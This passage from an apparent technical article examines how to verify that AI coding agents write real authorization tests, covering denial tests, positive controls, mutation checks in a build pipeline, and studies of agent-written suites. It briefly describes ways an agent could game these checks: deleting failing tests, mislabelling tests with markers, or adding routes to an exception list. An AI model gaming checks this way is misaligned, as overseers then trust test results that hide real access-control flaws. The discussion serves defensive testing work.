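The normalized score would be flawed for authorization because if no test calls the list endpoint, that endpoint's mutant drops out of the calculation and the suite's score rises. The authorization score should count every non-equivalent mutant, including those in handlers that the tests never reach.

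When the models received the faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to whether their tests found the bug. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores in this case. Mutation testing starts with tests that pass on the original program, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails on it. To get a passing suite, the team would have to discard the tests that expose the bug.

Likewise, if the invoice service is missing the tenant condition, a correct Birch test fails immediately, and the programmer should repair the handler before making any mutants. If someone deletes or reverses the failing test so that mutation testing can begin, the final score may be high even though Birch can still read Acme's invoices.

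The study used Java unit tests and mostly models from 2025, none working as coding agents with access to a whole project. The bugs it used were not specifically about authorization. It supports cautious use of mutation scores, but it doesn't establish how well an authorization score would predict real access-control vulnerabilities.

### Before-and-after counts from practitioners

A team that uses such a rule could report how many authorization faults its tests detected before and after adopting it. The literature search did not cover such reports or earlier research on authorization mutants, so both may exist.

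The closest example already discussed is Marri's banking application. Marri disclosed the principles and the number of violations with and without them, which is more useful than a general claim of improvement. But the counts measure violations in the code and don't show whether tests would detect a missing check.

Hora and Robbes quote instructions about mocks from three projects' rule files. The file for Apache Superset, a data-visualization program, only specifies which kinds of mock to use. The file for browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, says "Never mock anything in tests", with an exception for language models. Five agent commits in that repository added mocks, and two of them did not seem to fall under the exception. The file for Home Assistant, a home-automation program, tells agents to mock external services, and 61 of the project's 87 agent test commits added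 mocks.

The counts for browser-use and Home Assistant are roughly what their instructions would suggest. But neither project has a count from before the instruction existed, and a program that connects to many household devices probably needs more mocks anyway. The browser-use example shows that even a categorical rule may not prevent every violation.

How much a before-and-after report can establish depends on what it discloses:

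| What the report gives | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| The number of authorization tests before and after | The agent wrote more tests, which may or may not detect faults |
| The vulnerabilities that the new tests exposed | The tests found real faults, but the number they missed is unknown |
| Authorization mutants detected before and after, on the same version of the application | The new suite is better or worse at detecting those faults |
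| Repeated runs of the same tasks with and without the rule, with the same agent and hidden tests | The rule changed the tests or the code, if the difference is larger than the variation between runs |

A report that gives mutant counts should also publish the mutants and list those excluded as equivalent. Otherwise, a team could raise its score by excluding mutants its tests missed. The report should also identify who chose the mutants, because an agent that writes both the mutants and the tests may overlook the same endpoint in both.

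## Checking outside the prompt that the required tests exist and work

Most teams run their tests in a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that starts whenever someone proposes a change and blocks the change if a step fails. The pipeline runs the same steps whether a person or an agent wrote the change, and whether or not the rule file loaded. It can't decide who should be allowed to read an invoice, but it can check three things about the invoice service's tests:

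- Every route that takes a record identifier has a denial test.
- Every denial test has a positive control.
- A route's tests fail when its authorization check is missing.

### Finding routes without a denial test

This check needs a list of routes and a list of denial tests. A web framework keeps a list of its routes in order to direct requests, so a script can read that list from the application. For the tests, the programmer or agent adds a label, which the Python test runner pytest calls a marker:

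```python
@pytest.mark.denies("GET", "/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
def test_birch_cannot_read_acme_invoice(birch_client, acme_invoice):
    ...
```

One more test compares the two lists when the full suite runs:

```python
def test_every_record_route_has_a_denial_test(request, app):
    routes = {
        (method, rule.rule)
        for rule in app.url_map.iter_rules() if rule.arguments
        for method in rule.methods - {"HEAD", "OPTIONS"}
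    }
    tested = {
        marker.args
        for item in request.session.items
        for marker in item.iter_markers("denies")
    }
    missing = routes - tested - PUBLIC_ROUTES
    assert not missing, f"No denial test for: {sorted(missing)}"
```

`PUBLIC_ROUTES` contains the exceptions, such as the route that serves style sheets. A person should approve additions to it, because adding a route there is the easiest way to make this test pass.

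Suppose an agent adds a spreadsheet export for invoices and no Birch test. The output is:

```text
No denial test for: [('GET', '/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/export')]
```

The agent sees this message if it runs the suite itself. Otherwise, the pipeline can return the message to the agent as a new task. The agent then writes a test in which Birch requests the export, and that test also fails if the handler lacks the tenant condition. Dipongkor and colleagues recommend a similar loop for coverage, in which agents check whether their tests run the lines they added before they submit a change.

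Some projects already check for untested routes. A change to the chat application Zulip makes a full test run fail if any endpoint is untested (Coveralls, 2016). *x0x 0.19.47* (docs.rs) contains a test that fails when a developer registers an endpoint without listing a test for it. Neither check requires a denial test, so the Acme test alone would satisfy both.

The invoice check can mislead because a marker is only a label. An agent could attach it to the Acme test, and a skipped test keeps its marker. A stricter version would record every request made during the test run, with its caller and status, and accept a marker only if the application refused a Birch user on that route.

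The list of routes can also be too short if it includes only routes with an identifier in the address. It would then miss `GET /invoices` and any bulk export that takes invoice numbers in the request body. The team can cover both by requiring every route to have either a denial test or an approved exception. Background jobs have no route, so they need a separate list.

### Pairing each refusal with a success

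A script can use the same request log to check whether each denial test has a positive control. For every refused request, it searches for a successful one with the same method, route and record, made by a caller whom the access matrix allows. It then reports the refusals without a match.

A team can also generate both kinds of test from the matrix. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* includes sample code that reads the matrix from a file and calls every service in every role. Each failure message gives the service, the role, and the actual and expected status. However, the sample distinguishes only between roles and always requests message number 1. To test the invoice matrix, the generator would also need data on which tenant owns each record.

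Barach (2026), in *AuthProbe*, describes a scanner that builds the positive control into its procedure. It reads the application's routes from an OpenAPI document, a standard machine-readable description of a web interface. Then it takes these steps:

1. It requests the list of records as each test user and treats the listed records as that user's own.
2. It fetches each record as its owner.
3. It requests the same record as another user who doesn't own it.
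4. It reports a leak if the request succeeds and the response contains the record's identifier.

The scanner tests only reads, and by default it fails the build when it finds a leak. On an artificial recruitment service, it found every leak that Barach had planted and reported none on a corrected version.

The first step can hide the most serious case. If no handler in the invoice service has a tenant condition, the list shows every invoice to both companies, so the scanner treats Acme's invoices as Birch's and skips step 3. It still reports that the invoice numbers are predictable, but only at medium severity, which is too low to fail the build. The script for the invoice service avoids this by taking the allowed callers from the matrix.

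### Removing the check and running the tests again

According to *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026), a test should fail immediately if someone accidentally removes an authorization check. To check this, the pipeline needs the location of each route's authorization check and the tests for that route. It runs the tests on the unmodified code, where they must all pass, and then on an authorization mutant without that check. The route passes if the denial test now fails and the positive control still succeeds. Otherwise, the pipeline reports the route and the removed code, because a mutation score for the whole suite doesn't identify the route the agent needs to work on.

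Finding the code to remove can be difficult, because the check may be in a shared function far from the handler. ABSENTIA, the system by Duarte and colleagues, could help by mapping routes to code. One agent identifies the framework, the database library and how the application decides who may see which records. Two more agents independently write search patterns for routes, permission checks and database queries. ABSENTIA combines the patterns, searches the source code with them, and records the file and line of each match, grouped by route. For the invoice page, the record would point to the query that contains the tenant condition.

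The map included the vulnerable route for 27 of the benchmark's 30 known flaws, and a stronger model didn't find the other three. The framework's own route list is therefore a safer inventory, and the map is more useful for locating the code behind each route.

Real mistakes can be subtler than a deleted condition. To test detectors, Yang and colleagues altered 33 real fixes so that the original attacks worked again. The altered code required a weaker permission in 20 cases, checked someone other than the caller in 4, and logged the failed check but let the request continue in 9. Each kind of change would make a useful mutant for the invoice service.

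Agent-written tests may often miss such changes. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found that model-written unit tests scored 0.10 out of 1 for exercising `catch` blocks and checked specific exceptions less consistently than some other behavior. It did not test authorization, so its results are only a reason to expect gaps there.

The initial run on unmodified code exposes tests that fail even when the code is correct. In a mutation check, such tests would appear to detect every mutant. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe discovering after their experiment that their software had called every test function without arguments. Parametrized tests, which run one function with several sets of inputs, therefore failed on every program, including the correct ones. The invoice service could easily have the same problem, because the 16 cells of the access matrix are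 natural inputs for a parametrized test.

### What ABSENTIA implies for automatic review

ABSENTIA's results suggest that an agent would both miss flaws and raise many false alarms if a team instead used it to search the code for missing authorization checks and block any change in which it found one.

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 known flaws, but in two of those cases it still reported the flaw after the developers had fixed it. In 8 of the 11 misses, an agent read the vulnerable route without reporting the flaw. Results also varied between runs when Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of eight smaller applications. It found 68% of the flaws in an average run, 75% in at least one run, and 50% in all five. A report with no findings is therefore weak evidence that every route has its check.

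ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 findings per benchmark case. A language model checked a sample of them against the code and confirmed 51%, and a security researcher confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. If every finding blocked a release, someone would have to read dozens of reports, about half of them wrong.

Agents can do better when someone tells them which endpoint to examine. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex pairs of vulnerable and corrected endpoints. The agents flagged 92% and 97% of the vulnerable versions, but also 12% and 23% of the corrected ones. At those rates, reviewing 220 correctly protected routes would produce roughly 27 to 50 false alarms, though recently corrected endpoints may be harder to judge than typical ones.

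Automatic review is more useful as a source of new tests. Each ABSENTIA finding describes a request that should violate a stated rule, but ABSENTIA doesn't run the application to check. If the access matrix forbids the request, an agent can turn it into a denial test with a positive control. If the application allows the request, the flaw is real. If it refuses the request and the control succeeds, that attack doesn't work, although a slightly different one might.

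### A separate test author

Sion and April tested whether a separate author's tests catch faults that an agent's own tests miss, using small Python services for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and a test suite from a specification with ten requirements. A second session of the same model, without access to the first session's reasoning or tests, wrote its own suite from the specification alone, then read the code and added more tests.

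The researchers ran both suites on versions of the services with 46 deliberately inserted faults. Over five runs, the builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the separate author's tests detected 95.4%. The two suites did equally well on 34 of the faults, including all those in the equipment service, so the difference came from the other 12.

The builder's final programs were correct in every run, but its tests were incomplete. For example, the document service had to tie a user's place in a long list to that user. The builder didn't test this, so its suite still passed when the researchers changed the code to tie the place to a login session instead. An agent could write a correct tenant condition for the invoice export but not test it, and a later change could remove the condition unnoticed. A separate author can write the tests that the builder misses.

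Having another company's model write the tests did not improve detection. Tests written by GPT-5.5 detected 85.1%, the same as the builder's own tests. This was only one pair of models, so the result may reflect a difference in ability, but it suggests that a fresh session is worth trying before another company's model.

A separate test author doesn't help when neither author knows the policy. Sion and April give the example of a requirement that users may read only their own documents, which leaves open whether an administrator may read them all. No agent in the experiment raised that question, although the separate author raised at least one question in 91% of runs when it had only the specification. As with the share feature, the code and tests can then agree on the same wrong rule. A human tester given the same incomplete task would also have to guess, so whoever writes the tests needs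 the approved access matrix.

The separate author should also write the denial tests before reading the handler, just as *AuraForge*'s first agent describes the threat without seeing the repository. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that tests written from faulty code often require the faulty behavior. Between 37% and 57% of such tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that exposed a fault. An author who read OpenEMR's faulty prescription patch could write a test requiring the application to refuse physicians.

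A separate suite can also block correct code. After correcting for the problem with parametrized tests, Sion and April found that only 0.7% of the separate author's tests wrongly failed on their correct reference program. But one failing test is enough to block a release, so the suite would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The builder needs a way to dispute a test, and a person should settle the dispute by checking the matrix.

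### Costs, and the case for keeping the instruction

The published figures cover only the separate author and the audit. The other entries in this table are estimates for the invoice service.

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Instruction alone | The rule's text in every session, plus the agent's work on up to 16 tests for the basic operations on a record type |
| Checks for denial tests and positive controls | A short script to write and maintain, then little time per run |
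| Removal of authorization checks | Work to locate the checks, then one extra run of a route's tests for each mutant |
| Separate test author | 67,000 to 126,000 tokens for each small service |
| ABSENTIA audit | About $0.20 per route; a median of $44 per application, with a range of $2 to $316 |

The team can reduce the repeated work by testing mutants only for routes that a change affects. ABSENTIA can reuse earlier results for routes whose code hasn't changed. In the benchmark, a median of 37% of results were reusable, but a change to a widely used file could require a new audit of every route.

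The scripts use few enough resources to run on every change. They matter most when an agent ignores the rule, because an agent that ignores it once will probably do so again. The separate author and the audit are easier to justify for sensitive records or before a major release.

The instruction is still worth keeping because it can prevent failures that the pipeline would report only after the agent has finished. Without it, an agent that doesn't write denial tests on its own will need another round of work for every new endpoint. The instruction also covers background jobs, which the route list omits.

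When a check fails, the agent also needs the authorization rules to respond properly. A failure message such as "No denial test for the invoice export" identifies the missing test, but doesn't include the expected status or the location of the policy. An agent that sees only this message might copy the expected result from the faulty handler. The team can add "Follow the authorization rules in AGENTS.md" to the message, which also directs the agent to the file if the file didn't load at the start of the session.
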